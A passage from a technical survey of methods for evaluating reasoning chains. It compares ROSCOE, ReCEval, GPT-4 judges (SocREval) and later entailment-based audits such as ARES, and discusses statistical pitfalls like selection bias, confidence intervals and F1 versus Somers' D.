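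Selection can also put a paper's own proposal at a disadvantage. *SocREval* compares GPT-4 with the best-performing score from each older suite. Because that choice uses the test labels, it overstates the older suites' performance and makes the comparison harder for GPT-4 than one against a score fixed beforehand.

### Guarding against selection

The cleanest remedy is to choose the score on one set of chains and report its D on another. This reduces precision, since splitting the GSM8K chains leaves four hallucinations in each half and raises the standard deviation for that error from 0.21 to 0.30. Splitting is pointless for repetition. Teams that have both inserted errors and human labels can instead choose a score on the inserted errors and test it on all the human-labeled chains. They can also use theory to pair scores with errors before looking at any data, for example Repetition-Step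 with repetition and Source-Consistency with factuality. A failure then shows that a score doesn't measure what its name suggests.

Confidence intervals would have prevented many overconfident comparisons. A simple way to get one is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws 200 chains at random from the original 200, with replacement, recomputes D, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two metrics, the researcher computes D for both on each resample and uses the difference, because chance variation in the sample of chains affects both metrics. If the researcher picked the best of several scores, that selection has to be repeated in every resample, or the interval will be too narrow. The bootstrap doesn't work well when one group is tiny. With two faulty chains among 200, about 13% of the resamples contain no faulty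 chain, so D is undefined for them.

A researcher who tests many combinations of scores and error types can correct for the number of tests. The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by that number. For eleven scores and nine error types, it requires a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. On GSM8K, this raises the minimum agreement needed for significance from 0.16 to about 0.29 for missing steps and from 0.41 to about 0.73 for hallucinations. The correction is too strict because the scores overlap.

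A permutation test accounts for the overlap directly. It shuffles the annotators' labels among the chains, keeping each chain's nine labels together, and records the most extreme value anywhere in the table. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a value as extreme as the observed one. Each D should first be divided by its standard deviation from the formula above, or nearly every extreme value will come from the rarest error.

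### What D does not measure

D does not measure how many false alarms a user would get. Suppose a threshold catches 75% of the faulty chains and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The next table applies these rates to a common error and a rare one, again among 200 chains. Precision and recall here are computed over chains instead of steps, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

| | 81 faulty chains | 8 faulty chains |
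|---|---|---|
| Faulty chains flagged | about 61 | 6 |
| Other chains flagged | about 12 | about 19 |
| Precision | 84% | 24% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

The metric separates the two groups equally well in both cases, so D would be the same. But in the second case, a person who checked the flagged chains would find about three false alarms for every real error.

F1 ignores the sound chains that the metric correctly leaves alone, and it depends on how common the error is. Flagging every chain gives an F1 of 0.58 if 81 of 200 are faulty, and 0.08 if 8 are. D is 0 in both cases because all the scores tie. A reported F1 of 0.58 may therefore be worthless or impressive, and the reader can't tell without the number of faulty chains. F1 also needs a threshold, and tuning it on the test chains creates the same selection problem as picking a score there. Golovneva and colleagues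 found that suitable thresholds differ between datasets. This weakness doesn't show up in D, which is computed within each dataset.

Mixing datasets can create a correlation that is absent from each one. For example, one dataset might contain 100 chains for easy problems, all scoring 0.9 and ten of them faulty, and another might contain 100 chains for hard problems, all scoring 0.5 and fifty of them faulty. D is 0 within each dataset because every chain has the same score. Over all 200 chains, D is 0.48 because the hard problems have lower scores and more faulty chains. Something similar may happen within a single dataset if long chains contain more errors and also score lower because of their length. Collecting several chains for each problem and counting only pairs that share a problem would remove the effect of difficulty, but not of length. It would also match one of the uses that Prasad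 and colleagues propose, which is choosing among 20 sampled solutions to the same question.

Finally, a metric can do well on a chain-level D by ranking faulty chains low, even if it locates the error in the wrong step. In the apple example, ReCEval's information gain was lowest for the correct subtraction, but the faulty chain still ranked below the corrected one, so this would count as a success under D. Anyone who wants to repair a chain or train a model on step-level feedback needs to know where the error is. In the usual test, the metric must identify the first faulty step, and its answer counts as right only if it matches the annotators' choice exactly.

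Exact location is a strict and sometimes unfair measure. Pointing to step 4 when the error is in step 3 counts as a complete miss, and finding later errors earns no credit. A random guess is right 25% of the time in a four-step chain but only 5% of the time in a twenty-step one, so results for short and long chains aren't comparable. Exact location also works poorly for missing steps, which have no location in the chain, and annotators may reasonably disagree about which existing step to mark.

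Sound chains need separate treatment, because the right answer for them is that no step is faulty. Zheng and colleagues compute one accuracy for faulty chains and another for sound ones, then take the harmonic mean. A metric that locates the first error in 60% of faulty chains and finds no error in 90% of sound ones scores 72%, while one that flags a step in every chain scores 0. Zheng and colleagues also call this score F1, but it combines two accuracies instead of precision and recall, so it can't be compared with an F1 from a study that only tests whether metrics detect that a chain contains an error.

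## Running language-model judges on the same chains

To use a language model as a judge, a researcher shows a general model the problem and the chain and asks for a rating. This requires no embeddings, entailment model or fine-tuning. Hangfeng He, Hongming Zhang and Dan Roth tested this approach in *SocREval* on chains that annotators had already rated for ROSCOE, so the judge can be compared directly with the older metrics.

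The team's judge, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), rated the 756 annotated chains from GSM8K, e-SNLI, DROP and Cosmos QA. The team left out SemEval because Golovneva and colleagues could not release its annotations. Versions of GPT-3 had written all the chains, so the judge was much stronger than the models it graded.

### The prompts

The plain prompt asks whether the response answers the question "in a well-justified manner" and requests a whole number from 1 (incomprehensible and wrong) to 5 (clear and correct). It also shows the judge one rated chain from the same dataset. The team then tried three additions, which they named after techniques of the Socratic method:

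- Clarify the criterion ("definition"): the judge must consider both the explanation and the answer.
- Analyse first ("maieutics"): the judge must discuss the chain in words before rating it.
- Solve first ("dialectic"): the judge must write its own solution before rating the chain.

The full prompt combines all three, so the judge solves the problem, analyses the chain and then rates it. The table gives Somers' D between each method's scores and the annotators' 1-to-5 quality ratings.

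| Method | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, reference-free | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| ReCEval | 0.36 | – | 0.22 | – | – |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| + clarify the criterion | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| + analyse first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| + solve first | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
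| GPT-4, full prompt | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| ROSCOE with human solutions | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – | – |

The DROP value for ReCEval comes from Prasad and colleagues, and the other values come from *SocREval*. Even with the plain prompt, the judge beats the reference-free metrics by a wide margin on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, e-SNLI, it does slightly worse than ROSCOE.

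On GSM8K, a D of 0.82 means the judge correctly ordered between 82% and 91% of the pairs of chains with different human labels, depending on how many of its ratings tied. ROSCOE's 0.32 corresponds to 66% if none of its scores tie.

### Why solving the problem first helps

On GSM8K, adding the solve-first instruction raises D from 0.57 to 0.74, more than either of the other additions. It is also the only addition whose removal from the full prompt lowers D substantially, from 0.82 to 0.62. Removing the clarified criterion gives 0.83, and removing the analysis gives 0.81.

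One of the problems suggests why. Peter has $42 and pays $7 for a ticket and $7 for popcorn each time he goes to the movies. The chain subtracts $14 for popcorn, divides the remaining $28 by the ticket price and concludes that he can go four times. Every calculation is right, so no single line looks wrong. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 rated the chain 5, while the annotators gave it a 2. When GPT-4 solved the problem first, it found that $42 pays for three visits at $14 each, and it also gave the chain a 2. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 rates the chain without writing down any working that could reveal the mistake.

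The instruction helps much less on the other datasets, where each chain contains a verdict on whether a claim is supported, followed by an explanation. Working out that the verdict should be "yes" doesn't show whether the explanation is good. In one e-SNLI problem, two women embrace while holding packages, and the claim is that they are holding packages. The chain's verdict is correct, but its explanation is about why the women might be embracing.

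On e-SNLI, analysing first raises D from 0.24 to 0.58 by itself. Annotators found missing steps, the most common fault in these explanations, in 40 of the 151 chains. The plain prompt apparently failed to detect this fault, with a D of −0.04, and analysing first raised that to 0.45.

### Is the judge still reference-free?

The full prompt is reference-free in the usual sense, because no human has to write a solution, but the judge's own solution serves as a reference. *SocREval* compares it to the "pseudo references" that some summarisation metrics generate. References also help ROSCOE, whose best D on GSM8K rises from 0.32 to 0.81 when it can use human solutions. The judge reaches about the same level with a reference it writes itself.

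One of the team's examples of a successful rating shows that a self-written reference can be wrong. In the problem, Blake runs back and forth on a 100-yard field 15 times. Kelly does so once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. Blake covers 3,000 yards and Kelly 2,920, a difference of 80. The chain counts only one direction for both runners, leaves out Kelly's first run and gets 140. The annotators gave the chain a 2.

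With the solve-first instruction alone, GPT-4 made similar mistakes, got the same 140 and gave the chain a 4. With the full prompt, it counted both directions but left out Kelly's first run and got 280. It then gave the chain a 2, which agrees with the annotators even though GPT-4's own solution was wrong. The error did no harm here because 280, like the correct answer, differs from the chain's answer. If the chain had been correct, the same error could have led GPT-4 to reject it.

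Solving the problem correctly doesn't guarantee that the judge will rate the chain sensibly either. In another problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second. The chain correctly gives 9 points in total. GPT-4 solved the problem first and also got 9, but then gave the chain a 1.

These failures occurred on grade-school problems, most of which GPT-4 could solve. On harder problems, a judge is more likely to repeat the chain's mistake in its own solution. Later studies have tested newer judges on such problems.

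It is also unclear how much of the 0.82 comes from judging the reasoning. The annotators generally gave high ratings to GSM8K chains with right answers and much lower ones to chains with wrong answers, so a judge could do well by comparing the chain's final answer with its own and ignoring the steps. A useful baseline would give a chain 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, but *SocREval* compares its prompts only with ROSCOE and ReCEval.

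### Overrating wrong answers

With the plain prompt, GPT-4's ratings were close to the annotators' for chains with right answers but too high for chains with wrong answers. In one problem, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The chain correctly finds 9 Scottish unicorns, then multiplies by 2 without dividing by 3 and answers 18. The annotators rated it 2 and GPT-4 rated it 4, so a filter that keeps chains rated 4 or higher would have kept it.

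If the judge had raised its ratings of all chains equally, D would not have changed, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. But raising only the bad chains' ratings brings them closer to those of the good chains and produces ties. The appendix of *SocREval* gives enough data to estimate how many. The average D is 0.40 for the plain prompt and 0.58 for the full one, and the average Kendall's tau is 0.49 and 0.58. These tau values must be tau-b, since the basic version of tau can't exceed a positive D. Squaring the ratio of tau-b to D gives the number of pairs that people rated differently divided by the number that the judge did. The result is about 1.5 for the plain prompt and 1 for the full one, so the judge separated only about two thirds as many pairs as the annotators with the plain prompt, and about as many with the full prompt. The estimate is rough because it uses averages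 over four datasets.

The full prompt's advantage is 0.18 by D but only 0.09 by tau-b, which penalises ties less. Exact agreement with the annotators' rating improved little, from 48% to 52% of chains. The average distance from their rating fell more, from 0.91 to 0.68 points. Accuracy in separating chains rated 5 from all others rose from 69% to 80%.

The full prompt reduces the overrating but doesn't remove it. One chain's answer is that a football team won 7 of its 22 games, when the right answer is 15. The annotators and GPT-4 with the plain prompt both gave it a 1. With the full prompt, GPT-4 found the right answer and explained the mistake, but still gave the chain a 3.

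### Results by error type

The judge gives one rating per chain and does not name the errors. *SocREval* nevertheless compares this rating with the annotators' error labels. The table shows the results on GSM8K. For ROSCOE and ReCEval, each value is the highest of several scores, chosen separately for each error type. "Logic" is the step-level error that Golovneva and colleagues call coherency.

| Error type | Faulty chains of 200 | ROSCOE | ReCEval | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, full |
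|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.35 | – | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Logic | 57 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Grammar | 4 | 0.34 | – | −0.16 | −0.24 |
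| Repetition | 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The judge is far ahead on the four common errors, and the samples are large enough to take those differences seriously. Its lead on missing steps is the most striking, because the older metrics' formulas are least able to detect that error. ROSCOE leads only on errors found in 13 chains or fewer, where choosing the best of many scores inflates the result most.

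Redundancy is the most plausible of these leads, because ROSCOE also has much higher values for it on the other three datasets. Averaged over all four, its best D for redundancy is 0.69, against 0.34 for the full prompt. This is partly because an overall rating reflects both whether an error is present and how much people mind it.

The appendix has the figures needed to check this, but they are easy to misread. For GSM8K, D between the annotators' missing-step labels and their own quality ratings is 0.73, compared with only 0.10 for both redundancy and hallucinations. The team concludes that missing steps and poor coherence influence people's ratings most. But every rare error has a tiny D in this analysis, including 0.02 for repetition, probably because the team used the quality rating, not the error label, as the first variable. D then divides by the number of pairs with different ratings,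 so an error found in eight chains can't reach a high value.

Dividing each value by the number of pairs in which only one chain has the error corrects for this. That number is 9,639 for missing steps, 2,431 for redundancy and 1,536 for hallucinations. After the correction, hallucinations are 86% as strongly linked to low ratings as missing steps are, so the annotators did mind them. Redundancy is 54% as strongly linked as missing steps, which is nearly the same as the ratio between the full prompt's values for the two errors (0.44 and 0.92).

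The judge detects reasoning errors well on GSM8K but poorly on Cosmos QA, which is about everyday stories. On Cosmos QA, the full prompt has a D of 0.42 for overall quality but only 0.03 for logic errors and 0.06 for commonsense errors, where ROSCOE's best scores reach 0.35 and 0.28. With 48 faulty chains, the difference for logic errors is hard to attribute entirely to picking ROSCOE's best score. The annotators' quality ratings on Cosmos QA are also only weakly related to logic errors, so a judge can match those ratings well without detecting such errors.

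### How fair is the comparison?

The main comparison favours ROSCOE and ReCEval because the team used each suite's best score on each dataset. D also favours metrics with continuous scores, because it gives no credit for a pair that the judge rates equally.

The judge has its own advantage because its instructions closely follow the question the annotators answered, whereas no ROSCOE score is meant to predict overall quality. Self-Consistency, for example, is meant to detect contradictions, and could do so perfectly while missing most of what lowers a rating. A weighted combination of the ROSCOE scores would be a closer match for the judge, with the weights fitted to some of the human ratings and tested on the rest.

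The team also compared its prompts on the same chains that supply the final results. Three optional instructions give eight possible prompts, all reported in the appendix. Choosing the best of eight could inflate its result somewhat, but it can't explain the whole lead over ROSCOE, because the plain prompt already had about half of that lead on GSM8K and most of it on DROP and Cosmos QA. Small differences between the longer prompts are less trustworthy. On GSM8K, DROP and Cosmos QA, leaving one instruction out of the full prompt raises D by 0.01 to 0.03. For a new task, the team recommends testing each instruction separately and combining those that help. This would require a new set of human ratings to choose the prompt and a second set to estimate its performance fairly.

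GPT-4 may also have been trained on the problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI mixed part of GSM8K's training set into the model's training data and checked that the test set was not included. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) casts some doubt on this, because its detection method flagged 32 of 50 GSM8K problems as probably in GPT-4's training data. That is a small sample, and such methods can produce false positives because they infer exposure from a model's behaviour.

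*SocREval* acknowledges the risk of contamination but argues that the large improvement over the plain prompt reduces the concern, because prior exposure should have left less room to improve. This argument is weak for GSM8K. Most of the gain came from instructing GPT-4 to solve the problem first, which would also be a good way to bring out any solutions it had memorised. GPT-4 was good at grade-school arithmetic, so the result can be explained without contamination, but only tests on problems written after its training could settle whether contamination played a part.

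### Rewording and cost

To see whether the results depended on the exact wording, the team wrote five paraphrases of the full prompt. Over the six versions, the average D was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Replacing the rated example with five others gave the same average and standard deviation. Results varied more within individual datasets, where the standard deviation was as high as 0.04 for the paraphrases and 0.03 for the examples, both on e-SNLI. All the paraphrases kept the instructions to solve, analyse and then rate, so the test shows that wording had little effect on the results but does not show whether those instructions matter.

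The full prompt cost less than 2.1 times as much as the plain one. The team's prices were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. A call with 800 input tokens and 250 output tokens would have cost about 4 cents, and rating all 756 chains would have cost about $30. That is cheap compared with expert annotation but expensive compared with ROSCOE or ReCEval, which run on small models.

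The judge needs no fine-tuning, which the team cites as an advantage. They say the older suites do require it, but this is true of only some of the metrics in those suites. ROSCOE's contradiction scores and ReCEval's entailment score use ready-made models, and the entailment score alone reaches ReCEval's 0.36 on GSM8K.

### GPT-3.5 inside ReCEval

*SocREval* changes both the method and the model. GPT-4's lead could come from being asked for an overall rating or from being far more capable than T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. In a small experiment that helps separate these explanations, Prasad and colleagues kept ReCEval's procedure but replaced its models with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT.

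For correctness, they asked GPT-3.5 to rate from 0 to 1 how well a step's premises entailed its conclusion. For informativeness, they asked it how likely the chain's answer was, given the steps so far. They developed the prompts on 10 chains and tested them on 50 chains from Entailment Bank with inserted errors.

| Inserted error | Usual model | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.89 | 0.86 |
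| Negation | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Swapped steps | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Repetition | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased repetition | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Redundancy | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The usual model for the last three rows is GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning. Prasad and colleagues name the entailment model as the usual model for the first three, but the values are identical to the best ReCEval results on their full test set. On that set, the 0.89 for hallucinations came from the fine-tuned T5-large, and the entailment score within a step reached only 0.71. The two columns may therefore describe different chains and different kinds of score. If 0.71 is the right comparison, GPT-3.5 was considerably better at detecting hallucinations than the entailment model it replaced.

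Fifty chains are too few to interpret differences of 0.03. If half of them were faulty, the 95% interval around 0.86 would extend about 0.15 in either direction. The experiment does show that a general model can take over these roles without obvious harm. Unlike a single rating, such a hybrid also still scores each step separately, which indicates where the problem might be.

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists October 23, 2026 as the API shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, one of the two judges, and for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a later version of the other. OpenAI has also scheduled GPT-5 for retirement in December 2026. Researchers can still recompute ROSCOE and ReCEval scores because the models those metrics use are available for download, but a judge that runs only on a company's servers is harder to preserve. The average D of 0.58 describes one model with one prompt, so anyone who uses the same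 prompt with a newer model needs to validate the judge again.

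## Repeating the comparison on later models and harder reasoning

The results in *SocREval* come from short GPT-3 chains, a 2023 judge and labels that Golovneva and colleagues collected for their own suite. Later studies have changed all three. The study with the newest judges compared them with a different entailment-based method, not with ROSCOE or ReCEval.

### Clinical reasoning in 2026

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, propose an audit in which a language model never gives a verdict on a step. It only answers narrow questions about which statements support which, and a fixed procedure combines the answers:

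1. The problem becomes the first statement, and the steps of the chain follow it.
2. For each step, the model takes earlier statements one or two at a time and labels their relation to the step as entailment, contradiction, neutral or "implied". Implied means that they make the step plausible without establishing it.
3. The procedure discards neutral links. It also discards implied links whose nearest premise is three or more statements back.
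4. It then searches backwards from each step. To pass, a step needs at least one supporting set of premises, and every premise in that set must itself trace back to the problem.

A step fails if it has no remaining links (an "orphan"), if its links never lead back to the problem ("unsupported"), or if earlier statements contradict it.

In the apple chain, step 1 follows from the problem and should pass, while "Fresh apples sell faster" should count as an orphan. The wrong sum in step 3 should fail if the model can add. Suppose the chain continued with "So the shop can fill two boxes of eight." This follows from step 3, but step 3 does not trace back to the problem, so the new step should count as unsupported.

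The team tested the audit on UroReason, a set of 40 real cases in paediatric urology. For each case, the small open model Qwen3-4B recommended the next clinical step and explained why, producing 305 reasoning steps in total. Two physicians, one with more than 25 years of experience, marked 160 of these as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, meaning vague, incomplete or only partly true. The team grouped the incorrect and uncertain steps as 145 problem steps.

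Eight models judged the steps directly, and four of them also supplied the labels for the audit. The last column of the table gives Somers' D, calculated here from the two percentages. For a yes/no verdict, D is the share of good steps accepted plus the share of problem steps flagged, minus 1.

| Method | Good steps accepted | Problem steps flagged | Balanced F1 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
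| Judge: GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 43% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Judge: Gemma 4 | 99% | 23% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Judge: GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 21% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Judge: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | 98% | 10% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Judge: Qwen3-30B | 96% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Audit with GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 64% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
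| Audit with GPT-OSS-20B | 56% | 59% | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Audit with Gemma 4 | 52% | 61% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Audit with Qwen3-30B | 59% | 51% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A judge's specificity is the share of problem steps it flags. Kohli and colleagues say specificity fell to between 0.04 and 0.41, although their results include 0.434 for GPT-5.4-mini. They conclude that judges put too much trust in fluent clinical prose.

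The judges accept too much, but the labels exaggerate this. The prompt offered only the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", with no equivalent of "uncertain". A judge that flagged all 74 incorrect steps and none of the uncertain ones would have a specificity of 0.51, higher than any of the eight judges achieved.

The audit's apparent advantage also depends on the choice of statistic. The paper ranks methods by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which heavily penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything. A coin toss would score 0.50, and the best audit scores 0.58. Measured by D, four of the eight judges separate good steps from problem steps better than the best audit does.

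The best audit flags 93 problem steps and 76 good ones, so 55% of its flags are right, compared with 48% for flagging steps at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags 59 problem steps and 16 good ones, so 79% of its flags are right, but it misses 86 problem steps. A hospital that wanted to catch as many problem steps as possible might still choose the audit, though its physicians would have to reread more than half of all the steps.

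These two methods differ in D by 0.14, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 on the simplest assumptions. The steps come from only 40 cases and one small model, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

When the same model fills both roles, the audit clearly helps only the weakest judges. D rises from 0.00 to 0.10 for Qwen3-30B and from 0.08 to 0.15 for GPT-OSS-20B, but it barely changes for GPT-OSS-120B and falls from 0.22 to 0.13 for Gemma 4.

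One case shows the kinds of mistakes the audit makes. The patient has had mild testicular pain, and an ultrasound shows enlarged veins. The chain includes the claim that an emergency is unlikely because there was no fever, blood in the urine or sudden severe pain. The physicians marked this claim as correct, but the audit labeled it an orphan. The audit also accepted a vague remark about "a benign vascular or mechanical cause" that the physicians had marked as a problem.

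Between 38% and 46% of the UroReason steps were orphans, compared with 26% to 32% in mathematics. Kohli and colleagues take this as a sign that clinical chains contain many unanchored claims. But the audit rejected 41% to 48% of the good steps, so many of the orphans were sound. Physicians rely on medical knowledge that the case notes don't state, and a search for support within the text will tend to reject steps that use it. The audit can also pass a false premise that the model rates as plausible, along with everything that follows from it.

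The mathematics test used 100 chains with 916 steps from Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest D of the eight judges, at 0.49, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.43. The four audits ranged from 0.27 to 0.36. All the judges and audits had a higher D in mathematics than on the clinical cases. Most of the judges are small or mid-sized models, so neither test shows what the strongest judges of 2026 can do.

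### ROSCOE and ReCEval on other labels

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares ROSCOE, ReCEval and an LLM judge on the same steps. It uses ROSCOE's two contradiction scores and ReCEval's entailment and contradiction scores, but replaces the original classifiers with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-4B. The same model also serves as the judge, reading the whole chain and rating every step at once. The comparison therefore tests the procedures with the model held constant.

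The steps came from two collections, PRMBench and DeltaBench. PRMBench contains solutions to competition problems, some of them modified to include errors of nine types. DeltaBench contains much longer chains. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for unsound ones. "All earlier steps" means asking the model whether everything written so far entails the next step. ARES is the team's own method.

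| Method | PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE Self-Consistency | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| ROSCOE Source-Consistency | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| ReCEval, within a step | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ReCEval, between steps | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Judge | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| All earlier steps | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
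| ARES | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

On PRMBench, the judge beats all four suite scores with either model, as GPT-4 did in *SocREval*. Its lead of 0.07 to 0.12 over the best suite score is smaller than the gaps on GSM8K, but the two benchmarks' results use different statistics, and the suites now use a much better entailment model.

On DeltaBench the order reverses. The GPT-4o-mini judge put nearly every step in the same class, and its macro-F1 of 0.38 is lower than every suite score. You et al. think the long chains caused this, and they note that judges sometimes returned the wrong number of step ratings. The same model reached 0.70 when it assessed one step at a time, which suggests that the difficulty was in rating many steps at once. A stronger model might manage that. Qwen3-4B did poorly on DeltaBench in almost every role.

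ROSCOE scored lower than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in an older study, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024). Undergraduates with a solid mathematical background labeled 159 solutions to competition problems, 83 of which contained a wrong step. All 159 had correct final answers, so a judge could not identify the flawed solutions by checking the answer. GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.60, while two ROSCOE scores reached 0.48 and 0.52.

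Those two scores were Repetition-Token and Repetition-Step, which measure repetition within a chain and don't take the problem into account. Their AUCs of 0.575 and 0.496 correspond to D values of 0.15 and −0.01. With this many chains, a useless metric would have a D between −0.18 and 0.18 95% of the time. We shouldn't expect a repetition score to detect a wrong calculation, so we can infer little from this result about the rest of the suite.

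More surprisingly, the same scores failed at a task closer to their purpose. On 300 other solutions, half of them with a redundant step, their D values were 0.08 and 0.05, again within the range of chance. This may be because a step can be useless without resembling an earlier one.

Xia and colleagues also trained evaluators on PRM800K, which has roughly 800,000 human step labels. The best one, built on a 34-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored 0.80 on the solutions with wrong steps, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4. You and colleagues found a similar advantage for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score steps. It scored 0.75 on PRMBench, which comes from PRM800K, but only 0.59 on logic puzzles unlike anything it was trained on. Where many labelled steps exist, a trained evaluator may therefore be a stronger alternative to a judge than either suite.

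### Checking a fact and checking an inference

ROSCOE and ReCEval use the same kind of entailment model for two different tasks, comparing steps with the problem and comparing steps with each other. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) tested these tasks separately in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, using a dataset called REVEAL. It contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, written by three models in answer to general-knowledge questions.

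Annotators first decided whether a step states a fact, draws an inference or does both. They checked facts against Wikipedia passages and inferences against the earlier steps. If a chain says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, "Texas has a bigger population" counts as a correct inference even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

Five annotators labeled each item, and their agreement was modest for a careful project with three pilot rounds (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences). The team moved the 18% of chains with the least agreement into a separate set and tested the models only on the rest, so every method probably looks better than it would on unselected chains.

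The next table gives macro-F1 scores. The entailment model is a T5 classifier with 11 billion parameters, trained on several entailment datasets. The others are prompted language models of the time, and their scores are only of historical interest.

| Model | Does the passage support the step? | Supported, contradicted or neither? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
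| PaLM-2-L | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The classifier was the best at deciding whether a passage supports a fact, although it was far smaller than most of its competitors. It was the worst at judging inferences, scoring 0.47 when accepting every inference would have scored about 0.45. Both suites use ready-made entailment models to check whether a step is valid, and Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that such models may be unsuitable for this. Jacovi and colleagues did not run either suite, but ReCEval's classifier also learned from general entailment datasets and probably has the same weakness.

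The middle column is relevant to ROSCOE, whose logical scores depend on recognising contradictions. The T5 classifier also did poorly in that column, but a three-way choice puts it at a disadvantage because it outputs a single score for entailment.

Jacovi and colleagues also had models judge whether a whole chain was correct. PaLM-2-L scored 0.62 when it gave one overall verdict and 0.76 when the team combined its separate verdicts on each step. GPT-3's scores were 0.36 and 0.72. About 80% of the chains were faulty, which favours any procedure that rejects a chain for a single bad step, so part of the gain may come from stricter decisions rather than better ones.

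Judges are therefore the better choice for checking inferences in short chains, and have been since at least 2023. A small entailment model can still check a factual claim against a given passage accurately and with little compute. Entailment questions also help weaker judges on long or clinical chains, but in those tests a general language model answered the questions, not the kind of classifier that ROSCOE and ReCEval originally used. None of these studies compared a leading 2026 model with either suite, so we can't tell from them how large the gap is today.

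### Errors carried forward

Long chains raise problems that the 2022 test sets barely covered. For example, one mistake can make every later step wrong. A method that assumes all earlier steps are correct will accept "8 + 8 = 16" after "12 − 5 = 8".

ARES deals with this by going through a chain many times. At each step, the language model estimates the probability that the statements kept so far entail the new one. ARES then keeps the new statement with that probability and otherwise drops it. In the apple example, most passes would drop "8 left", and "16" would then have nothing to follow from. Each step's final score is its average probability over all passes.

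The number of passes comes from a standard bound. For a chain of m steps, N = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) passes keep every score within ε of its true average with probability at least 1 − δ. With m = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.1, this gives 265 passes. The "guarantee" in the paper's title covers only this sampling error. If the language model rates the false claim that 7 and 8 make 16 as correct, more passes will estimate that rating more precisely but won't correct it.

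To test the method, You and colleagues built ClaimTrees, a set of artificial puzzles with rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". They deleted one rule, which made the step that uses it and all later steps unsound. The table shows macro-F1 by chain length, with GPT-4o-mini in every role.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE Self-Consistency | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
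| ReCEval, within a step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| ReCEval, between steps | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Judge | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All earlier steps | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| ARES | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

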